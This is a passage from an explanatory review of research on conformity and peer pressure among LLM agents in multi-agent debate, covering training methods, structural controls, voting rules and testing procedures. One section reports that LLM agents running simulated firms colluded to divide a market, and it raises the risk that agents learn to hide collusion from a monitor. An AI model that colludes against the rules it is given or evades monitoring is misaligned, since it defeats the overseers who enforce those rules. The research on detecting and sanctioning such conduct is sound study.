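To compare prompts directly with training, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a benchmark called KAIROS. It simulates a quiz in which an agent sees four earlier rounds and then answers a new question alongside three to six scripted peers. KAIROS controls two things about the peers:

- **Past agreement.** In the earlier rounds, the peers gave the same answer as the agent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.
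- **Present behavior.** A peer can repeat the agent's own first answer, give a plausible wrong answer, or oppose the agent in an easier way. Against a right first answer, the easier opposition is an implausible wrong answer. Against a wrong one, it is the right answer.

Song and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tried versions of Weng and colleagues' Empowered Persona and Reflection, supervised fine-tuning on short model answers, and several forms of GRPO. The 10,000 training questions came from different datasets than the 3,000 test questions. The best form of GRPO put peers in the training prompts, let the model reason freely, and rewarded only correct final answers.

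| Method | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| Empowered Persona | – | 52.4% |
| Reflection | 55.0% | 48.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.3% | 44.2% |
| GRPO with peers | 65.6% | 60.7% |

The figures without a method and those for accuracy alone after fine-tuning are averages of the detailed results. Reflection starts from the same first answers as the unchanged model.

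GRPO raised agents' accuracy with peers by more than 9 points, while the persona raised it by about 1 point. Reflection and supervised fine-tuning both lowered accuracy with peers. On reasoning questions, the persona raised accuracy from 43% to 57% when agents worked alone, but only from 42% to 44% when they had peers.

It is less clear whether GRPO made agents more robust. The gap between agents' accuracy when alone and with peers was about 4 points in the unchanged models, 9 after fine-tuning and 5 after GRPO. According to the abstract, GRPO reduced robustness, but the average loss given in an appendix is slightly smaller after GRPO (7.3% in relative terms) than before it (7.7%).

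The second figure seems to contain a copying error. For Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning questions, the unchanged model's row lists the accuracies that a more detailed table gives for Empowered Persona. With the right accuracies, the average loss before training is about 6.5%. The abstract is therefore correct, though the difference is small.

Much of GRPO's benefit could have come from better general reasoning, so the most useful comparison is with GRPO training without peers. On reasoning questions, agents trained without peers scored 68.3% alone and 56.9% among peers. Agents trained with peers scored slightly lower alone (65.0%) but higher among peers (59.5%). Four of the five models did better among peers after training with peers. Training with peers therefore seems to add a modest benefit beyond practice on the questions alone.

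Song and colleagues also report the share of right answers that agents kept and the share of wrong answers that they corrected. These measures differ slightly from Resistance and Receptivity because the peers did not always oppose the agent or agree with one another. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the first share by 16 points and raised the second by 7, which looks like simple deference. In one model, it raised the correction rate from 44% to 95% when the agent was wrong and its peers gave the right answer, but fine-tuned agents often did worse than before when peers gave plausible wrong answers.

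GRPO raised the second share while keeping the first within a point of its original level. This is a gain in selectivity by the standard that one measure rises while the other holds steady. However, the trained models gave different first answers from the untrained ones, so each share covers a different set of questions before and after training.

The later conference version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, is more favorable to training. It reports that well-configured GRPO improves the accuracy and robustness of smaller models, which are more vulnerable to social influence than larger ones. It also reports that larger models benefit from prompts, which would make prompts more useful to designers who use large models than the table suggests.

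### What scripted peers teach

A common objection to this kind of training is that an agent may learn the habits of its scripted peers instead of how to judge answers. The script limits what an agent can learn. For example, KAIROS sets peers' past agreement with the agent at random, independently of what they do in the current round, so rewarding right answers gives the agent no reason to trust peers that agreed with it before. Past agreement also isn't the same as past reliability, since a peer that agrees with a wrong agent is wrong too.

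Peers' past agreement influenced untrained models. When peers gave a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had never agreed with it before, but only 54.0% if they always had. After GRPO training, the 54.0% rose to 57.7%.

A related group then made the record informative. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave small models two peers and five earlier rounds. One peer was right in every round, including the current one, and the other was always wrong. After training the models with a reward for right answers, the researchers changed the peers in two ways. In one test, the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer and the other gave the right one. In the other, both were wrong. These are the accuracies when peers stated only their answers:

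| Model and questions | Trained and tested without peers | Same peers as in training | Peers swap roles | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, code | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |

When the peers swapped roles, accuracy changed by 11 points at most. It should have fallen much more if the models had learned to rely on the peers' records, so they mostly chose between the two current answers. Accuracy fell sharply when both answers were wrong, although the same models could solve many such questions without peers. They seem to have learned that one of the two peers is always right, which was true throughout their training. Adding the peers' reasoning raised accuracy, but it still reached only 20% to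 49% when both peers were wrong.

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 74 questions. A set that small would make the changes after the swap uncertain, but the collapse is far too large to be chance. It shows that rewarding an agent for correct answers can teach it to accept its peers' correct answers without teaching it to resist their wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues responded by splitting the task in two. The agent first sees only the record and earns a separate reward for naming the more reliable peer. It then receives its own summary of the record, the new question and the peers' answers, and earns the usual reward for a right answer. They report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 30-billion-parameter model that ignored the record, and that the method brought leading models close to 100%.

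Such scores are less impressive if one peer is always right, because an agent can score well by identifying that peer and copying it. An agent that has learned to trust peers' track records will also be vulnerable when a reliable peer makes a mistake, so whether the method raises Resistance depends on how the agent responds to those mistakes.

Another way to avoid a fixed script is to let the model supply its own peers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained models on mathematics in four steps:

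1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. The method keeps only problems on which it got some right and some wrong.
2. The program picks two of the solutions, either at random or so that they represent the two most common answers.
3. The model reads both and writes new solutions.
4. Every solution from either round earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the program updates the model on both rounds together.

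Both of the chosen solutions can be wrong, so always picking one of them doesn't guarantee a reward. When the program uses the two most common answers, it shuffles their order, since otherwise the model could learn to choose whichever comes first. The model's mistakes change as it learns, so it has no fixed set of bad arguments to memorize.

Liu and colleagues report that this training improved both debate and solo performance. Agents trained on two solutions at a time, but the main test used five agents, so the benefit carried over to a larger group. But a gain in overall accuracy doesn't show whether agents became better at resisting peers' answers, at accepting them, or at mathematics. Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same errors.

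Their theory also suggests a limit on how much training individual agents can help a group. If the agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, then N agents count as roughly N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones in a vote. When ρ is 0.5, five agents count as only 1.7. Answers grow more alike as a debate goes on, so the vote can become less useful even if training improves each agent.

### Stating confidence and using it

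Peers can also tell an agent how confident they are in their answers. The group that studied Devil's Advocate and Question Distillation later trained agents to state their confidence and to use the confidence their peers state. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate for five rounds, with each agent giving a confidence score from 0 to 10 alongside its answer.

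They started from a mathematical result by Choi and colleagues. In a simple model of debate, an agent adds one count to an option for every peer that chooses it. Identical agents gain nothing, on average, from talking under this rule. For example, suppose an agent begins with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. If it then reads five answers, three right and two wrong, it has six counts out of ten for the right answer, which is still 60%.

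Now let each answer count in proportion to its confidence. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, the agent adds 2.4 counts for the right answer and 1.0 for the wrong one, and its belief rises to 5.4 / 8.4, or 64%. The improvement depends on right answers carrying more confidence than wrong ones. LLMs often sound sure when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained this with a second reward. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

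confidence reward = log(c) if the answer is right, and log(1 − c) if it is wrong,

where c is the stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1. An agent that is right 60% of the time earns an average of −0.67 by stating 0.6 and −0.98 by stating 0.9, so exaggeration costs it more than it gains. The total reward combines this with a reward for the right answer.

To find out whether the confidence reward mattered, Zhu and colleagues trained another version with only the reward for right answers. Both versions began their debates with five answers chosen for variety from a pool of ten. GPQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, were not part of the training. The table gives accuracy in percent:

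| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B: vote without debate | Qwen: no confidence reward | Qwen: with confidence reward | Llama 3.1 8B: vote without debate | Llama: no confidence reward | Llama: with confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8 | 89.3 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8 | 77.6 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 68.6 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
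| MMLU | 76.4 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| GPQA (new) | 33.5 | 35.3 | 36.1 | 29.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (new) | 88.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 85.4 |

The version with the confidence reward did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, but most of the differences are small. On the new question sets, the reward added less than a point in three of four cases and 2.2 points in the fourth, so confidence explains little of Llama's 6-point gain over voting on GPQA. Variety in the starting answers explains part of the other gains over voting. Without any training, Qwen debates that began with varied answers already scored 92.0% on GSM8K and 83.6% on CommonsenseQA.

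Zhu and colleagues also compared ordinary Qwen debates with confidence-trained ones that started from the same first answers. The trained agents corrected more of the wrong answers and kept right ones more consistently. This comparison includes all the effects of training, not just those of confidence. A more direct test would change only the confidence shown beside a peer's answer and check whether the agent responds.

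All the agents in a debate were copies of one model with the same training, and all groups had five members. A peer with different training might rate its confidence as 9 for every answer, and an agent that had learned to trust such ratings would follow it. This makes confidence training riskier where some peers come from another developer or may be hostile.

### Who can train, and how to adjust the result

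Most of these methods require access to the weights, which users of black-box models don't have. A designer could switch to an open-weight model, though it may be weaker at the task. The training can take relatively little compute by the standards of the field. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues improved a 70B model with conversations between much smaller ones. They and Zhu's team both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Teams that run their own model also avoid the unannounced updates that can undo a prompt's effect.

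Another partial answer is to train controllers outside the LLM. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train two small ones. One chooses which peers each agent reads, and the other sets how random the agent's output is. The agents' weights stay the same, so the method requires control only over what each agent reads and its sampling settings. Like all the methods above, it still needs training questions with known answers, which are scarce for matters of opinion or open-ended work.

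A trained disposition is also harder to change than a prompt. If a designer learns that some peers are compromised, they can edit a prompt in a minute, but a trained agent may keep listening to those peers until someone retrains it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that their training could make models less controllable and more "stubborn".

An agent that compares the evidence for two answers should need less adjustment than one with a fixed level of stubbornness, because it can yield to good peers and resist bad ones under the same setting. But its judgment is limited by its knowledge of the new task, and the balanced training covered only trivia. The two-stage method makes an agent simpler to adjust because it relies on a written summary of each peer's record, which a designer could correct when a peer becomes unreliable, without retraining the model.

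## Controls built into the system around the agents

Designers who can't train a model can still decide what each agent reads and what happens to its answer. These structural controls take decisions away from the agent. If the system hides a peer's name, for example, the name can't influence the agent, even if the agent would have disobeyed an instruction to ignore it.

| What the system decides | Example | What the agent still decides |
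|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Remove the names from peers' answers | Which answer looks best |
| When it sees it | Collect every agent's answer before any discussion | Whether to revise its answer |
| Whom it hears | Show each agent only two of its peers | How to respond to those two |
| How answers are combined | Take a vote, or weight answers by confidence | Which answer to submit |
| What follows from breaking a rule | Fine an agent that breaks it | Whether to break it |

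The changes in format and order that moved flip rates in Cho and colleagues' experiment also belong in the first row.

### Hiding who wrote each answer

In a typical debate, the prompt labels one earlier answer as the agent's own and the others as its peers'. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested what happens without these labels. They ran debates among five copies of a model, with each agent reading one peer's answer. They measured how often an agent that had disagreed with its peer switched to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy).

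They extended the counting model from the previous section by letting an agent's own answer add more or less to its counts than a peer's answer does:

conformity − obstinacy = [(count for peer's answer − count for own answer) + (weight of peer − weight of self)] / total count after the update

Suppose an agent has three counts for its own answer and two for its peer's. If each answer adds 1, the agent keeps its own with probability 4/7 (57%). If the peer's answer instead adds 3 because it comes from a peer, that probability falls to 4/9 (44%), even though the agent initially found its own answer more plausible. Without labels, the agent has no basis for weighting the two answers differently.

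For Qwen2.5 32B on MMLU, removing the labels reduced the difference between conformity and obstinacy from 0.608 to 0.024. Assuming the agent always picked one of the two answers, it followed its peer in about 80% of disagreements with the labels and about 51% without them. Most of the models favored the peer's answer when they could see the labels, but Mistral 7B favored its own on school mathematics.

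A difference near zero shows only that the agent treats both answers alike. An agent that chose at random would also score near zero, so designers need to measure accuracy separately. Hiding identities also removes information that is useful if some peers are more reliable than others. The two-stage training by Zhou and colleagues, for instance, depends on each peer's record.

Models can also be biased toward their own answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, an answer had more influence when the prompt presented it as the model's own. In a system like that, removing the labels that show who wrote each answer could make agents give up their first answers more easily, so a designer should test which way a model is biased before removing them.

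### Drafting alone

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared structural changes with prompts on the same task. They gave three Llama 3 8B agents different expert personas and had them discuss commonsense questions from StrategyQA. By default, one agent proposed an answer and the others tended to refine it instead of offering their own.

| Change | Kind of control | Effect on accuracy, in points |
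|---|---|---|
| Every agent drafts an answer before the discussion | Structure | +3.3 |
| Every agent drafts an answer, then sees only the solutions from the previous turn | Structure | +7.4 |
| Agents are told to respond critically | Prompt | +1.1 |
| Agents are told to share reasoning but no final answer | Prompt | −6.4 |

(The averages printed in the paper imply a gain of 4.5 points for the first change.)

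Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers, but variety can't be the whole explanation. The agents seem to have followed the instruction to be critical, since their answers became about as varied as they did under the most successful structural change, but accuracy barely rose.

The comparison covers one small model, one question set and one wording of each prompt, so it doesn't show that structural controls work better than prompts in general. The 7.4-point gain also applies only to groups that decide by voting.

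Hiding the discussion can also make a reviewer more independent. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents to accept or challenge a group's final answer, those that could read the discussion challenged it less often (60% less on StrategyQA). But the challenges did not improve the answers overall, and they made about 3% of answers to reasoning questions worse.

### Who hears whom

Designers can also restrict which agents communicate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes several common layouts. In a chain, each agent builds on the previous agent's answer, which uses little compute but passes errors along. In a star, one central agent collects the others' answers. In a sparse network, each agent hears from only a few peers.

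A fully connected group of seven agents exchanges 42 messages per round, while a ring in which each agent hears two neighbors exchanges 14. In the ring, an answer takes three rounds to reach the agents farthest away, which slows the spread of mistakes and corrections equally.

Some evidence favors sparse networks. *PEAR* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which sparse networks matched or beat fully connected debate while using much less compute. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites work in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while preserving useful information.

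Reducing the number of peers each agent reads doesn't always prevent conformity, however. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten identical agents, built on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics and science questions. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two of its nine peers. Agents that revised their own answers without seeing any peers were at least as accurate as agents that debated, and debating used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

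### When the system computes an agent's answer

A system can go further and calculate how much each agent's position should move. In an experiment by Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, seven agents judged whether claims were true or false. The agents stated an answer and a confidence level, but a formula decided each agent's official position:

score = [w × p × y + (1 − w) × sum of neighbors' (p × y)] / [w × p + (1 − w) × sum of neighbors' p]

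Here y is 1 if an agent calls the claim false and 0 if it calls it true, p is its confidence from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on the agent itself. If the score is at least 0.5, the system records "false". The agent counts as much as each neighbor when w is 0.5 and three times as much when w is 0.75.

One of their examples is the claim that spiders run toward people for protection when they sense danger, which is false. Four agents said so, with confidences of 0.63, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59. The other three called the claim true, with confidences of 0.58, 0.57 and 0.55. All seven could see one another's answers. For the agent that said "true" with a confidence of 0.58, the update at two values of w is:

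- **w = 0.5:** (0.63 + 0.61 + 0.60 + 0.59) / 4.13 = 0.59, so the system switches it to "false".
- **w = 0.75:** (0.25 × 2.43) / (0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 3.55) = 0.46, so it stays with "true".

None of the four correct agents would change its answer under this update, whatever the value of w. Yet by the third round, all seven agents called the claim true, with confidences between 0.71 and 0.80.

The formula can't have started this change, so the change must have come from the agents' own text, which the system didn't control. In every round, the agents read their neighbors' explanations and stated a new answer and confidence, which the formula then used to set how answers counted. The idea that spiders head for the nearest cover apparently spread this way.

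Han and colleagues compared a star, a three-level hierarchy, rings with two to five neighbors per agent, and a complete network. They used 448 claims checked by the fact-checking site Snopes. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time alone, and in groups it achieved:

| Weight on self (w) | Star | Ring, two neighbors | Complete network | Rounds to agreement, complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 70% | 74% | 5.8 |
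| 0.25 | 75% | 73% | 77% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 75% | 82% | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 82% | 79% | 85% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 77% | 78% | 80% | 2.9 |
| No formula | 71% | 71% | 76% | 5.0 |

A weight of w = 0.75 worked best in all three networks. In the paper's results, accuracy falls at w = 1 and agreement comes sooner as w rises, although its text says that accuracy in the star rises steadily with w and that a lower w can speed up agreement. At w = 1 the formula gives neighbors no weight, so agents could agree within three rounds only by changing their stated answers after reading one another's reports.

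The complete network was also more accurate than the ring, which suggests that agents in the ring missed useful corrections. But when agents had many neighbors and gave themselves little weight, the group tended to be more confident in its mistakes. Han and colleagues report only that standard errors were below 0.09, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. They also chose the best weight using the same claims they used to report its accuracy.

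In a star, the group's accuracy depended on which model was in the center. The group was right 82% of the time with GPT-4o in the center and GPT-3.5 in one of the two branches, and 77% of the time with the two models swapped. The central agent's prompt also includes the sentence "Avoid majority-following; reason on merits", so this structural control contains a meta-instruction. Han and colleagues didn't test the star without that sentence.

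### Voting and consensus

Once the agents have answered, the system needs a rule for turning several answers into one. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven. Four were forms of voting, in which agents chose one answer, ranked the answers, approved as many as they liked, or divided 25 points among them. The other three required more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents to agree on a solution. The averages for Llama 3 8B were:

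| Questions | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The voting averages exclude approval voting, which failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases. Agents often approved every answer and the votes tied, so a rule that works for people with firm preferences can fail with agreeable agents.

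Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning, but the evidence for voting is weaker than the averages suggest. Voting showed a large gain on MuSR with the 8B model, which often failed to follow the prompt when it worked alone or under consensus. The 70B model didn't have this problem, and the large gain disappeared. On SQuAD, voting did better mainly when the passage contained an answer, while consensus did better when it didn't. StrategyQA showed almost no difference between the two.

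Voting also took more rounds of discussion than consensus, averaging 3.4 against 1.4. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as agents discussed for more rounds before voting, so discussion length may account for some of the differences between rules.

A vote can also discard a correct answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the share of questions that at least one of ten agents answered correctly was up to 32 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right. No decision rule could recover all of these lost answers, because ten guesses at a four-option question will often include the right one by luck.

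### A written ban and a system of fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between a rule in the prompt and a rule that the system enforces. In its simulated market, pairs of agents run competing firms that each make two products. Every round, each agent chooses how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and the more the two firms make of a product, the lower its price. Economists call this a Cournot market.

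The agents can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and their prompts tell them to maximize long-run profit. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its competitor. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one builds on, the price of each product is

price = 100 − total output / 2.

If each firm earns as much as it can given what the other produces, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices settle near $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800.

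Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by concentration and specialization. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. Specialization is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output. They compared both measures with the competitive outcome and combined them into a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the example, dividing the market raises concentration from 0.54 to 1 and specialization from 0.27 to 1, which is level 4 on the scale.

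They tested three conditions:

- **No governance.** The agents pursue profit with no rule about collusion.
- **A written ban.** The prompt prohibits coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. It adds that the firms' decisions may be monitored.
- **Monitoring and sanctions.** A program checks public market data for signs of collusion. It issues warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), and can suspend a firm. Firms that change course can regain good standing.

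The fines are meant to make collusion unprofitable even for an agent that cares only about profit. In the example, dividing the market earns a firm an extra $356 per round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so it removes the expected gain if the firm has at least a 56% chance of paying it each round. With a 75% fine, a 26% chance is enough.

Each condition had 90 runs, split among GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three pairs that mix them:

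| Measure | No governance | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at level 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at level 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average level, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average level, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average level, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

Sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The ban had little effect on average, though collusion fell in Grok and rose in GPT-5 Mini. With only 15 runs per combination, either change could be due to chance.

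Agents still learned about the sanctions through text. In every round, each firm's prompt included a notice with its current status and its competitor's. A penalized firm could also read its penalty rate and the total it had paid. The notices advised firms on how to recover, with instructions such as "Diversify across commodities". The notices were more specific than the written ban and changed with the firm's situation, so some of the improvement may have come from better instructions.

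Two more conditions would separate these effects. In one, firms would receive the same notices but pay no fines. In the other, they would pay fines without notice and could learn about the sanctions only from their falling profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tuned the sanctions in pilot runs but describe the ban as a fixed text. A ban worded with similar care might have worked better.

The collusion scale can also miss collusion when firms don't specialize. Suppose both firms make 30 units of each product. Prices are again $70, and each firm earns $1,500, more than it would by competing. But because the firms split both markets evenly, this outcome scores 0. The monitoring program might detect it, because one of its signals is output that stays similar across firms. Total profits were lower with sanctions, but fines explain part of the drop, so it doesn't show how much prices fell.

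The threat of sanctions alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. So a designer who copies this approach should expect to keep enforcing the rules, and should check that agents don't learn to hide their collusion, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

### When structure makes little difference, or does harm

Structural controls can't make up for agents that reason badly. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of three or four agents solve logic puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). A team's accuracy before the debate was the best predictor of its accuracy afterward. Other things being equal, a team that started 10 points higher finished about 6 points higher.

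Wu and colleagues found no statistically clear effect from showing agents one another's confidence, adding a second round of debate, or changing the order in which they discussed the puzzle's characters. Larger teams did better, but the fourth member was always the strongest agent, so the improvement may reflect that agent's ability rather than team size. The study didn't vary who could hear whom, whether agents knew one another's identities, or how the team decided, so its results cover only some kinds of structural control.

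Their experiment also shows what a designer could lose by restricting communication. Teams solved 17% of the smallest puzzles before debate and 69% after it. GPT-5 broke ties, which may explain part of this gain, but individual agents also improved, from 35% to 77%. But when an agent faced a wrong majority, it corrected itself in only 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, depending on the model.

The wrong structure can do more harm than an instruction that agents ignore. A group that must reach consensus on SQuAD questions may score 13 points lower than one that votes. In a star network, a weak central agent can waste the work of stronger agents around it, and hiding identities can prevent agents from recognizing an unreliable peer. These problems arise whether or not any agent follows its instructions.

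### How to test a design

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend comparing how agents behave alone and in groups. They suggest varying how strongly the peers agree, the order in which agents contribute, the number of rounds and the way the system combines answers. Together with the experiments in the preceding sections, this suggests a procedure for testing an instruction, a structural control or both:

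1. **Set a target in advance.** For example, Resistance should rise by at least 10 points while Receptivity falls by no more than 5.
2. **Measure changes that have nothing to do with peers.** Have each agent answer alone, then ask it to reconsider without showing it any other answers.
3. **Write several versions of the instruction.** Five is a reasonable minimum. Include a control with no instruction and another with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Report the range of results, not just the best one.
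4. **Test right and wrong peers.** Show the agent unanimous groups of each kind and measure Resistance and Receptivity. Then repeat the test with divided groups, which are common in practice.
5. **Test the instruction and the structure separately and together.** This requires four versions of the system: neither control, the instruction alone, the structure alone, and both.
6. **Run complete groups of real agents.** Compare their final accuracy with a vote on their first answers and with agents that revise alone at the same cost. Also count how often the whole group agrees on a wrong answer.
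7. **Confirm the result on new questions.** A wording or weight that looks best among many candidates may have been lucky.

Step 5 can show that a control is unnecessary. In this invented example, the instruction is to ignore peers' credentials:

| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials shown | 70% correct | 74% correct |
| Credentials hidden | 76% correct | 76% correct |

The instruction helps only while the agents can see the credentials. Hiding them works better and makes the instruction redundant.

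The test also needs enough questions. To estimate a change in Resistance to within about 5 points, a designer may need about 770 initially correct answers in each condition. Estimating Receptivity with the same precision would take as many initially wrong answers, so an agent that is right 75% of the time would have to answer about 3,100 questions in each condition. Using the same questions in every condition usually reduces these numbers.

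Good results in tests with scripted peers may not carry over to real use. Reid and colleagues point out that social pressure may be subtler in real use and that questions may not have clearly right answers. After launch, designers should review a sample of conversations in which agents changed their answers, and repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model.
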